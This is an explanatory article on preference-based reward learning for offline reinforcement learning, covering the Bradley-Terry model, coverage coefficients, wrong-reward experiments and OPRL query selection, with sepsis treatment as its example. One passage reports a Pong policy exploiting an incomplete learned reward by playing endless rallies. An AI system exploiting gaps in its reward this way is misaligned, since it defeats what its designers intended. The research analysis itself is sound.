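# Preference elicitation for offline reinforcement learning

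## Learning a policy from recorded data and comparisons

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities of actions) for each situation, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without new trials. The training needs a reward, a number for how good each step was, but many records contain no trusted reward. Preference elicitation is one way to obtain one. People choose the better of two behaviours, and a program infers a reward from their choices. Every answer takes someone's time, so part of the problem is deciding which pairs to show.

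Intensive care is the usual example. Suppose a clinic with years of treatment records wants advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 25,370 intensive-care stays from one hospital, each divided into four-hour steps over at most 72 hours. Each step has 48 variables describing the patient and one of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors.

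The clinic may not experiment on patients, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that using a partly trained policy on them would be out of the question. The clinic also lacks an agreed reward. The obvious candidate, survival, is rewarded only once, at the end, and counts a full recovery the same as leaving with failing organs. Researchers have tried adding intermediate rewards for falling lactate or a better organ-failure score. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) object in *medR* that the weights in such rewards are largely ad hoc, that small changes in them can produce a very different policy, and that nobody can test a proposed reward on patients.

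A doctor who cannot score two courses of treatment may still be able to say which one went better. It is hard to know how far to rely on such comparisons, and on records that other people made for other purposes, when learning a policy.

### States, actions and returns

The standard formal description is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s (the patient's 48 measurements), someone takes an action a (one of the 25 treatments), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. This is an approximation for patients because, as Xu and colleagues point out, their true physiological state is observed only indirectly, through measurements taken at irregular times.

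A trajectory is one run of states and actions, such as one patient's stay, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

R = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; γ = 1 means no discounting. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Its value is the average return it would earn if used, and the best policy has the highest value. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records. In the clinic, this is the unwritten, combined habit of many doctors.

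### Why training fails on actions the records do not contain

A policy that only copied the doctors would need no reward at all. The purpose of offline reinforcement learning is to do better than the records, which means acting differently from them somewhere, and at that point the training has to estimate what would have happened. Many methods do so through a value function Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It has to satisfy

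Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the largest Q(s′, a′))

For each recorded step, the training program computes the right-hand side and moves its estimate of the left-hand side towards that value. The record contains s, a and s′, but not a′. The maximum is taken over every action a′ available in the next state, including doses that no doctor gave to a patient in that condition. For those doses, the neural network that represents Q is extrapolating.

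Suppose the next state allows three doses. Doctors gave two of them, and the network's estimates for those, 4 and 5, are roughly correct. Nobody gave the third, whose true value is 1, but the network estimates it at 8. Training uses the maximum estimate, so with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the earlier state is valued at 7.92 instead of the correct 4.95. The next pass of training carries the error one step further back. The finished policy steers patients towards this state and then gives them the worst of the three doses.

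An online learner would try the third dose, see the bad result and lower the estimate. Offline training cannot make this correction, and Levine and colleagues stress that the errors accumulate from one iteration to the next. The errors also tend upward instead of averaging out, because taking a maximum over many wrong estimates favours the ones that are too high. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still describes the problem as the key challenge of the field. The remedies it names are keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy or learning value estimates that are deliberately low (pessimism).

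Errors can also compound once the policy is in use, because a small mistake takes the patient into a state that the records hardly contain, where further mistakes are more likely. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result on plain imitation. Even if every recorded state were labelled with the best action, a learner with an error rate of ε per step could make on the order of H²ε mistakes over H steps. If it could collect the best actions for the states it actually reaches, the figure would be Hε. For the 18 steps of a 72-hour record and an error rate of 1%, that is about 3.2 mistakes against 0.2, ignoring a constant in both bounds. These are worst-case figures, but they assume the learner is given the best action for every recorded state, and the clinic's learner is not.

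If good treatment appears nowhere in the records, it may be impossible to discover from them. Offline learning therefore depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the data represent a given policy's behaviour.

### From answers to a reward

People give comparisons more consistently than scores, which is why Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. On simulated robots, they found that a reward fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied widely in size. On Atari video games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

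To get from choices to numbers, nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. For two trajectories A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), the probability that the labeller (whoever answers) prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A has a return of 2 and B has a return of 1, the probability of choosing A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. A labeller who fits the model would choose A roughly three times in four, and would choose B the rest of the time through random error.

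The second form of the formula contains only the difference between the returns, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the factor exp(100) cancels. We can therefore never tell from the answers whether a course of treatment was good in absolute terms, only how it compared with another. Doubling the returns to 4 and 2, however, raises the probability to 0.88, so the scale of a fitted reward reflects how decisively the labeller chose.

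The free constant in the reward does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, because adding 1 to the reward of every step raises both returns by the same amount. It does matter when the lengths differ. An extra point per step adds 18 to the return of a full 72-hour record but only 6 to that of a 24-hour one, so training on the altered reward favors policies that prolong the stay. Tan and colleagues sum rewards over stays of different lengths, so in their case the answers also constrain the constant.

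Fitting a reward model, usually a neural network that predicts r(s, a), means finding the rewards under which the collected answers were most probable. The program minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ]

where the sum runs over all answered pairs and μ is 1 if the labeller preferred A and 0 if the labeller preferred B. Take the pair with predicted returns 2 and 1. If the labeller chose A, the pair contributes −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it contributes about 1.31, and the training pushes the two returns towards each other and, if nothing else opposes it, past each other. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as μ = ½, which pulls the returns together, and left out pairs that the labeller could not compare.

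The model assumes that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. At a difference of 10, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 22,000. This assumption is not especially safe, because real labellers get distracted at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps the error rate at 5% or more however wide the gap.

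An answer also reflects the total reward over a sequence of steps, so it doesn't identify which hour of treatment made the difference. The reward model can only infer each step's contribution by fitting many pairs at once, which is one reason a few dozen answers are much more useful in a simple maze than in a record with 48 variables.

### The basic procedure

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes the simplest form of the procedure, in which the questions use recorded segments. A variant uses simulated segments instead, so the first step of the general version can use either.

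1. Cut the recorded trajectories into segments, or fit a transition model to them (a function that predicts the next state) and simulate new trajectories with it.
2. Choose a pair and ask the labeller which is better.
3. Fit the reward model to all the answers so far. Return to step 2 until the query budget, the number of questions allowed, runs out.
4. Use the reward model to attach a predicted reward to every recorded step.
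5. Train a policy on the newly labelled records with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

Step 4 turns a few answers into a large training set. In one of Shin and colleagues' maze tasks, 15 comparisons were enough to label a million recorded steps, and the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards. The answers came from a simulated labeller, a program that uses the hidden true reward and makes no mistakes. In a larger maze, 15 comparisons were too few.

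The procedure can also produce behaviour that nobody recorded. In another experiment, the records showed a point-like robot travelling between random places in an open maze, and no segment contained a full lap. One of the researchers favoured counter-clockwise movement when answering questions, and the trained policy circled the maze indefinitely. Each stretch of the lap was somewhere in the records, so the training could join them, and the answers supplied the direction. Six volunteers later taught the same behaviour in a small pilot study.

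Tan and colleagues followed the same outline with the sepsis records but replaced the doctor at step 2. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and scored the course of the illness from 1 (death after a rapid decline that treatment might have altered) to 5 (good recovery), and a program then paired patients with different scores. This produces comparisons with almost no human effort, but the results depend heavily on the summaries and the model's reading of them.

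### Two kinds of evidence

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) keeps the recorded data and people's answers to comparisons in separate datasets. It fits a transition model to the records, which are evidence about what actions cause, and a reward model to the answers, which are evidence about what people want. Its bound on the final policy's shortfall has one term for each model.

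Recorded data and comparisons cannot substitute for each other. If no patient in a certain condition ever received a high dose of vasopressors, more comparisons of recorded stays will not show what the dose would do. A doctor who prefers a simulated recovery to a simulated decline shows which outcome they want, but does not confirm that the simulated treatment would lead to it. Likewise, more records would not show whether a slightly lower risk of death is worth two more days on a ventilator.

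The records may already contain evidence of what people want, since the doctors were presumably trying to do something sensible. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this evidence to infer a reward from the actions people took. In its classical form, it assumes that those actions were close to optimal. Tan and colleagues argue that clinical practice often violates this assumption, because doctors differ in expertise and hospitals differ in their protocols. Comparisons don't require near-optimal actions, because a labeller can rank two mediocre treatments even if neither is right.

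Two recorded stays usually begin with patients in different conditions, so a judge who prefers the stay that ended well may be responding to how ill the patient was on arrival, not to the treatment. Christiano and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with robot clips that started from different positions. Their method still worked, but they could generate new clips, which a clinic cannot do. Including the patient's state in the reward model helps to the extent that the 48 variables capture severity. Tan and colleagues' main finding is that treatment closer to their policy went with more days free of organ support. For this reason, they present it as an association, not as an effect of the treatment.

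### The formal problem

Pace and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to state the problem formally. Their measure of success is suboptimality, the gap in expected true return between the best possible policy and the learned one. Write V(best) and V(learned) for the two values, both under the true reward and in the true environment. Someone first chooses a tolerable gap ε and a tolerable probability of failure δ. A strategy for choosing questions is correct for a budget of N answers if

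V(best) − V(learned) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ

and the aim is to reach this with N as small as possible.

The definition applies only to values of ε at or above a floor, ε_T, which is the suboptimality that would remain if the learner had the same records but knew the true reward. Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and the records are so limited that even perfect knowledge of the reward leaves a gap of 12. A target of 20 then leaves 8 points for errors in the reward model, and asking more questions can reduce only those errors. A target of 10 is below the floor, so the clinic should look for better records before asking its doctors more questions. As Pace and colleagues note, the floor is not strictly a lower bound. An error in the learned reward could happen to offset an error in the transition model, but this can't be relied on.

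This goal requires a good policy but not an accurate reward everywhere, so a question whose answer could not change the choice of policy is unhelpful, even if the reward model's estimate is very uncertain there. In the situations that motivate the method, such as the clinic's, users cannot measure suboptimality from their own data because they know neither the true reward nor the value of the best policy. Researchers can measure it in a simulator, and a theorem can bound it under assumptions, for instance that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the true reward lies within the class of functions the learner considers.

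### Origins

The methods developed from online preference learning, where the learner can act in the environment while people give their preferences. In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, a policy generated behaviour, people compared clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model trained on their choices guided the policy. All three processes ran at the same time. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 human answers per task, the system nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robotics. Results on Atari games, using 5,500 answers, were more mixed.

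One of their control experiments suggests a risk for offline methods. When they collected all the answers at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what it missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. They concluded that feedback in general has to continue while the policy learns. However, the policy in that experiment could move into situations that the early clips had never shown, and the reward model had no basis for judging them. An offline method cannot show people how its new policy really behaves, so it has to restrict the policy to behaviour that the records and the answers support.

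In a 2021 workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan moved preference learning to fixed records. Earlier methods had to run a behaviour, physically or in a simulator, before anyone could judge it, whereas theirs replayed segments already in the records. Their 2023 paper extended the experiments and renamed the method Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). Pace and colleagues then added a formal statement of the problem, guarantees for OPRL, and a new method, Sim-OPRL, which collects preferences between trajectories simulated in a transition model. In their tests, Sim-OPRL needed fewer answers than OPRL.

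The number of answers needed has remained a problem since. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still describes low query efficiency as a barrier, and attributes it to questions that explore the records inefficiently and policies that over-optimise the learned reward. The second cause is the same problem as with unrecorded doses, except that the error is now in the reward model.

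## Examining the recorded data before asking for preferences

Some records are so one-sided that a policy trained on them does well whatever reward is used, so people's answers add little. Other records lack data needed to learn the wanted behaviour, which more answers can't supply. Checking for both problems before asking the doctors for preferences can save their time.

### Training on a meaningless reward

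In 2023, Shin and colleagues looked for the first problem in 17 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour, mostly from simulated robots, that researchers use to compare offline methods. They discarded the true rewards and gave every step the same reward instead, either zero or the average of the dataset. They trained a policy on each version and scored it in the simulator with the true reward. Their summary figure is

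degradation = max(T − B, 0) / (T − W) × 100%

where T is the score after training with the true reward. B and W are the best and the worst of three other scores, which come from the two policies trained on trivial rewards and from a policy that acts at random. A high figure means that the true reward made a large difference.

In Maze2D-Umaze, a ball has to reach a fixed place in a small maze, and the records show it travelling to places chosen at random. Training scored 104.4 with the true reward, 56.5 with the constant reward and 55.0 with the zero reward, while random actions scored 49.5. The degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87.2%. The paper gives 87.3%, presumably from unrounded scores. In Hopper-Medium, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and a moderately good policy produced the records. Training scored higher with the constant reward (1,192.8) than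 with the true reward (1,152.1), so the degradation is 0%.

| Dataset | Degradation | True reward | Zero | Constant | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Halfcheetah-Random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 |
| Halfcheetah-Medium-Replay | 4.6% | 4,138.2 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | −285.8 |
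| Hopper-Medium | 0.0% | 1,152.1 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 |
| Hopper-Random | 0.0% | 123.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 18.3 |

Only five of the 17 tasks reached 20%, and Shin and colleagues used those five for their main experiments. On the other 12, a good score would have been little evidence of a learned reward's quality. The reward mattered most when the recorded data was random or served many purposes, and hardly at all when an expert had produced all of it.

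A low figure can have other causes, though. The formula uses the better of the two trivial rewards, so Hopper-Random gets 0% even though its score fell from 123.3 to 29.1 when the reward was zero. The figure also depends on the algorithm. The scores above come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which stays close to imitation. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions, the true reward scored 5,602.9 on Halfcheetah-Medium-Replay and the constant only 1,145.4. By the formula above, that is a degradation of about 73%, against 4.6% with AWR, which got less out of the true reward on the same data.

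A third algorithm, BEAR, showed no degradation on Maze2D-Medium because it scored only 18.6 even with the true reward, well below the score of random actions. The test is therefore informative only when it is run with the algorithm one intends to use and read alongside the raw scores.

### Why a meaningless reward can work

Part of the explanation is imitation. AWR trains the policy to repeat recorded actions, and gives each one the weight

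exp((return that followed − average return from that state) / β)

where β sets how strongly the better actions count. If every reward is zero, both returns are zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1. The policy then simply copies the records, which is a good outcome if an expert made them.

A constant reward can do better than that when recorded runs differ in length. Suppose the reward is 1 per step without discounting. From some state, one recorded action led to 10 more steps before the robot fell, and another led to 4. The average is 7. With β = 3, the weights are exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so the first action counts about seven times as much as the second. When each run ended gives information about hopping, even though the reward itself contains none. This probably explains why the constant reward did so much better than zero on Hopper-Random. A negative constant would instead favour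 the actions that led to an early fall.

Some policies trained on wrong rewards outperform the recorded behaviour, so imitation alone can't explain their performance. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. They used three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On Hopper, these policies often beat both the recorded behaviour and plain imitation, and occasionally beat the policy trained on the true reward.

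They attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with a bias in the data, and illustrate it with a small grid containing a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. During data collection, any run that touched the lava was stopped, whereas an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The learning algorithm assigns the lowest value to anything after the point where a run was cut short. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from an action recorded n times, so the penalty is ten times as large for an action seen once as for one seen 100 times. The best plan is therefore to stay in situations that the data covers well for the whole episode, which means going to the key. All three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy. Plain imitation failed because a recorded move can still lead to a place where the records stop.

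Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data the survival instinct. Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

maximise the return under the reward supplied, subject to never leaving the recorded states and actions

They prove that many existing algorithms behave this way. Whether the result is good depends on the data. The data have a positive bias if, for every wrong reward under consideration, every policy that solves this problem has nearly the best possible value under the true reward. Expert data often have this bias, because a policy can stay within them only by doing what the expert did. So do data in which longer runs are better, usually because someone stopped the bad ones.

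The effect weakened or disappeared where the data lacked this bias. Every Halfcheetah run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so length can't distinguish good runs from bad ones, and training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The "medium-replay" datasets for Hopper and a two-legged walker come from many different policies, so an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some good and some bad. Training on these datasets with wrong rewards generally did worse than training with the true one.

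Li and colleagues also propose a measure of the bias, J / (J − W), where J is the best achievable return and W is the worst return from the three wrong rewards. If J is 100 and the wrong rewards yield 90, 80 and 50, the measure is 2. If the worst of them yields 90, it is 10. Because it uses the worst wrong reward, this measure indicates how much damage a bad reward could do, whereas Shin and colleagues' formula uses the best trivial reward to indicate how much room is left for a learned one.

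A clinic can't calculate either figure, because both require scoring policies by the true reward, but it can check why its records end. In the sepsis data, a stay can end early through death or recovery, so a record's length is a poor guide to its quality, and the result may depend on how the training program treats the end of a record. Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also work against what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the intended behaviour.

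Filtering the recorded data can sometimes create a helpful bias. In a preliminary experiment, two standard algorithms trained on a safety benchmark with every unsafe step removed achieved results comparable to those of the best specialised methods. The resulting policies were mostly safe, except on one group of tasks.

### When a learned reward is worse than none

In 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the wrong-reward test on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Li and colleagues had also used Meta-World, but all of their runs came from a competent scripted controller, most of them with some noise. Only 5% of Yang and colleagues' runs came from a competent controller, and the other 95% came from a version that chose a random action 80% of the time. The table shows the wrong-reward results beside those of two methods that learned a reward from ten comparisons, Shin and colleagues'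 OPRL and Yang and colleagues' own OPRIDE.

| Task | Zero reward | Reversed reward | OPRL, 10 answers | OPRIDE, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee-push | 7.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| disassemble | 9.3 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| hammer | 38.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

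OPRIDE's ten answers clearly helped on "sweep". On "push" they raised the score by less than two points over the zero reward, and on "soccer" the reversed reward did almost as well as OPRIDE. OPRL scored below the zero reward on six of the seven tasks, although the gap on "disassemble" is about the size of the reported spread.

The gap between 57.5 and 10.6 on "push" may come partly from a difference in algorithms. The paper's main text describes the same data and learning algorithm throughout, but its appendix reports that the wrong-reward runs used Li and colleagues' code and settings. The runs with learned rewards used implicit Q-learning, which weights recorded actions much as AWR does, so with a reward of zero it should come close to imitation. The paper's score for imitation on "push" is 1.2, far below 57.5, so the wrong-reward runs probably used a different, more pessimistic algorithm.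 OPRIDE's score on "push" with ten answers also varies, from 59.1 in one table to 50.9 in another. With 20 answers it reaches 76.8, so a learned reward does eventually help there.

Shin and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison because they used the same algorithm for the learned and the trivial rewards. They reported the learned rewards on a scale where random actions score 0 and the true reward scores 100. Converted to that scale, the constant reward scores 106 on Hopper-Random. The learned rewards scored between 65 and 87 across five ways of choosing the comparisons to label, even though the simulated labeller made no mistakes. The constant reward also beat all five on three of the other four Hopper datasets. Each score averages only three training runs, so some of these gaps may be noise, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

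With a zero reward, the policy imitates the recorded data or stays safely within it. A reward fitted to ten answers changes the policy's behavior, and if the fit is poor, the change may be for the worse. Anyone who trains on preferences should therefore also train a policy with no reward as a baseline, to check whether the answers made things worse.

### Coverage of states and actions

Li and colleagues point out that varied records make a good reward more necessary but also make a better policy possible. A clinic that hopes to improve on its doctors' habits therefore needs to know whether its records contain the data needed to learn a better treatment.

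The simplest measure of coverage compares how often a target policy, the one we hope to match, would do something with how often the records show it:

C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states s and actions a

Here d(s, a) is the share of steps at which the target policy takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the same share in the records. If the target policy gives a certain dose to patients in a certain condition at 10% of its steps, and the doctors did so at 2% of theirs, the ratio is 5. If the doctors never did so, the ratio is infinite and the records don't cover the policy.

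This is a concentrability coefficient for a single policy, and a standard assumption in offline learning theory is that it is finite. Li and colleagues note that, in the worst case, nobody can guarantee to match the best policy without this assumption. It is still fairly modest, because the records need to cover only the policy we want and can omit any number of bad treatments.

The clinic doesn't know the best policy in advance, but it can check whether its records cover candidate policies. If some doctors suspect that earlier vasopressors would help, it can count how often patients in the relevant condition received them early. If the count is zero, it can drop the idea or look for other records before asking anyone for preferences.

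Ratios of this kind treat every state as unrelated to every other, which is too strict when a neural network can generalise from one patient to a similar one. Yang and colleagues therefore use a coefficient based on errors. A value function should satisfy the equation that links the value of one step to the value of the next, and any mismatch is an error. Their coefficient is

(average squared error where the target policy goes) / (average squared error on the records)

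for whichever candidate value function makes this largest. If a function can have an error of 0.01 on the records and 0.04 along the target policy's path, the coefficient is at least 4. The simple ratio C is an upper bound on it, so coverage may be much better than C suggests. The same idea works for a transition model, with errors in the predicted next state.

### Coverage of rewards

A reward learned from comparisons needs a coefficient of its own, since the answers reveal only differences between returns. The standard definition comes from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They pair trajectories of the target policy with trajectories of a reference policy, for which the recorded behaviour is a natural choice. In words, the coefficient is

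C_r = (average error in the return difference between target and reference) / (root-mean-square error in the return difference on the labelled pairs)

again for the candidate reward that makes it largest. If C_r is 3, a reward model that is typically wrong by 1 point on the pairs people judged could be wrong by 3 points about the advantage of the target policy.

Pace and colleagues use a similar coefficient, defined over the distribution of pairs in the preference data. The records fix the coverage of the transitions, but the coverage of the rewards also depends on which pairs the program asks about. If the program draws pairs uniformly from the records, it gets whatever coverage the records have.

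Whether C_r is finite depends on whole trajectories. Suppose a treatment has two steps, and doctors always gave a high dose exactly once, half of them at the first step and half at the second. We want to evaluate giving a high dose at both steps. Each dose appears at each step in half of the records, so the step-by-step ratio is only 2. If the records included a reward for each step, we could find the value of a high dose at each step and add the two.

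We can learn from comparisons only whether the doctors prefer high-then-low to low-then-high. If they are indifferent, a high dose might be equally helpful at both steps or equally harmful at both, and we can't find out which by collecting more comparisons of these records.

Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that, in some problems, step-by-step coverage is enough when rewards are visible but not when people compare trajectories. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result and concludes that learning offline from preferences is strictly harder than ordinary offline learning.

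Covering whole trajectories can be much harder than covering single steps. Suppose a trajectory has ten steps and its states don't depend on the actions. At each step the target policy always chooses one particular action, which the doctors chose with probability 0.5, independently each time. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 at each step, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the whole trajectory. Out of 25,370 such records, we would expect about 25 to agree with the target at every step. With the 18 steps of a full 72-hour stay, the ratio would be 262,144, and we would probably find none.

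The figure of 1,024 is only an upper bound on the coefficient, and the actual value depends on which rewards we consider possible. Suppose first that each matching action adds its own unknown amount to the return. The worst case is a reward model that gets all ten amounts wrong by the same error e. The target policy has ten matches and an average record has five, so the model's estimate of the difference in their returns is off by 5e. The root-mean-square difference in matches between two random records is √5, or about 2.24, so the root-mean-square error on labelled pairs is about 2.24e. Dividing 5e by 2.24e gives a C_r of about 2.2, which is manageable.

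Suppose instead that people might care only about whether all ten actions match. A reward model that missed this would be wrong about one trajectory in 1,024, so its error on the labelled pairs would be tiny, but it would be completely wrong about the target policy. C_r is then about 22.6, even though the records are the same as in the first case. Zhan and colleagues allow rewards like this, which depend on the whole trajectory, while most practical methods assume that each step contributes separately, as in the first case. That assumption makes it feasible to learn from far fewer records, but it could be wrong. For example, a doctor might judge a treatment by whether it was consistent.

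### Building a behaviour from partial examples

When rewards do add up step by step, the records don't have to contain a complete example of the wanted behaviour. For example, Shin and colleagues used the same records to teach the maze robot to circle indefinitely, circle the other way, trace a Z and the digit 2, and stay near the top of the maze, changing only the answers. In a larger maze, 25 comparisons were enough to teach a robot to take a longer route to its goal to avoid a forbidden area in the middle.

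Shin and colleagues measured the effect in CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The records were 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, in which a program pushed the cart at random. A run normally ends when the pole falls, but they let every run continue, so the data included the pole swinging below the cart and the cart leaving the screen. In these runs, the pole was within 24 degrees of upright, with the cart in view, for an average of 23 of the 200 steps. After training on preferences for balancing, the average was 111 steps.

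With other answers, the policy learned to spin the pole. Clockwise spinning rose from 71 steps to 128, and counter-clockwise spinning from 72 to 190. These are total counts, so they don't show how long the robot kept going without a break. Also, 111 steps is only a little over half of the run. However, the robot learned these behaviors without anyone having to record a skilled performance first.

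Two recorded stretches can be joined only if one ends in a state from which the other begins, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next. That is easy in the maze, where the robot's position and velocity are enough. Two patients with the same 48 measurements may differ in unrecorded ways, such as the source of the infection. A policy that joins the first half of one patient's treatment to the second half of another's may rely on a recovery that neither patient could have had, and a coverage coefficient calculated from the 48 measurements would not reveal the problem.

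## Choosing comparisons from recorded segments

The clinic's 25,370 recorded stays form about 322 million pairs, and its doctors may have time to judge a few dozen of them. Many pairs would add little information. In some, one treatment is so obviously better that the reward model already predicts the doctors' answer. In others, no sensible policy would use either treatment.

The simplest approach is to draw pairs of segments at random. Other approaches score each pair by how much an answer would improve the reward model or, in some later work, by how much it would help to find the best policy. These approaches take more computing time and don't always do better than random choice.

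### The OPRL procedure

OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, follows the basic procedure given earlier and takes all its questions from the records. It chooses them as follows:

1. Form a pool of random pairs of recorded segments.
2. Ask about a few random pairs, and train several reward models on the answers.
3. Use the models' predictions to estimate how useful an answer would be for each pair in the pool.
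4. Ask about the pair with the highest estimate and retrain the models on all the answers so far. Return to step 3 until the query budget runs out.

The procedure needs several reward models because a single model's prediction doesn't show how well the answers support it. OPRL's standard version trains an ensemble of seven neural networks that start from different random weights. All seven are trained on the same answers, so their predictions tend to match on pairs like those already judged and differ on others. Another version takes less computation. It trains one network and runs it 30 times on each pair, switching off a random part of its last layer each time (dropout).

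In the maze tasks, Shin and colleagues started with five random pairs and added one chosen pair per round. For Halfcheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 measurements per state compared with the maze's four, they started with 50 pairs and added ten per round.

The number of random pairs at the start affects how much the later choices help. On Halfcheetah, choosing by disagreement improved on random choice more when the program started with 50 pairs than with 25 or 100. The researchers suggest that 25 answers are too few for the models' disagreement to mean much, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without careful selection.

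### Disagreement and information gain

The disagreement rule counts votes. If a fraction p of the models predicts a higher return for the first segment, the score of the pair is

disagreement = p(1 − p)

If seven models split four to three on a pair, its score is 4/7 × 3/7, or about 0.245. A six-to-one split scores 0.12, and a unanimous vote scores 0. Only four scores are possible with seven models, so in a large pool many pairs will tie for the highest score.

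Counting votes ignores how confident each model is. Suppose two models put the probability that a doctor prefers the first segment at 0.51 and 0.49. The disagreement is 0.25, the highest possible, even though both probabilities are close to 0.5. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the disagreement would still be 0.25, but the doctor's answer would be strong evidence for one model over the other.

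Expected information gain separates these cases. It uses entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain answer has 0. The score of a pair is

information gain = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probability)

The first term is high when the models' average prediction is near 0.5. The second is high when each model's own prediction is near 0.5, so subtracting it removes the uncertainty due to the labeller's randomness. If two models give the same answer probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the gain is about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.71 bits if they give it 0.95 and 0.05.

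Both rules depend on the models in the ensemble disagreeing wherever they might be wrong. If all seven models make the same mistake about a pair, the pair gets a low score and the program will probably never select it, whereas random choice gives every pair a chance.

### Results with OPRL

In 2023, Shin and colleagues compared random selection with four selection rules, using a simulated labeller that made no mistakes. The scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and training with the true reward scores 100. Each score is an average of three training runs.

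| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 61.3 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| Halfcheetah-Random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 | 100.6 | 91.7 |
| Flow-Merge-Random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 | 158.8 | 65.4 |

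Shin and colleagues compared ensemble disagreement with random choice on the five tasks where a meaningless reward did clearly worse than the true one. Ensemble disagreement scored 93.5 against 78.2 for random pairs on Maze2D-Umaze, but 89.0 against 110.1 on Flow-Merge, where the policy directs traffic at a highway junction. In their discussion, they write that ensemble disagreement outperformed random choice on all five tasks. In their table it did so on only four, and they acknowledge earlier in the paper that random pairs did best on Flow-Merge.

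With three runs, one failure can change an average a lot. The paper's appendix therefore also reports an average that gives the middle run four times the weight of the highest and lowest. On this measure, the lead of ensemble disagreement over random pairs falls from 15.3 points to 6.7 on Maze2D-Umaze, from 17.6 to 2.3 on Halfcheetah-Random and from 14.8 to 0.8 on Maze2D-Medium. The lead grows on Kitchen-Complete, but the true reward scored only 0.3 there, so a small change in the robot's success changes the percentage a great deal. The appendix gives no such figure for Flow-Merge.

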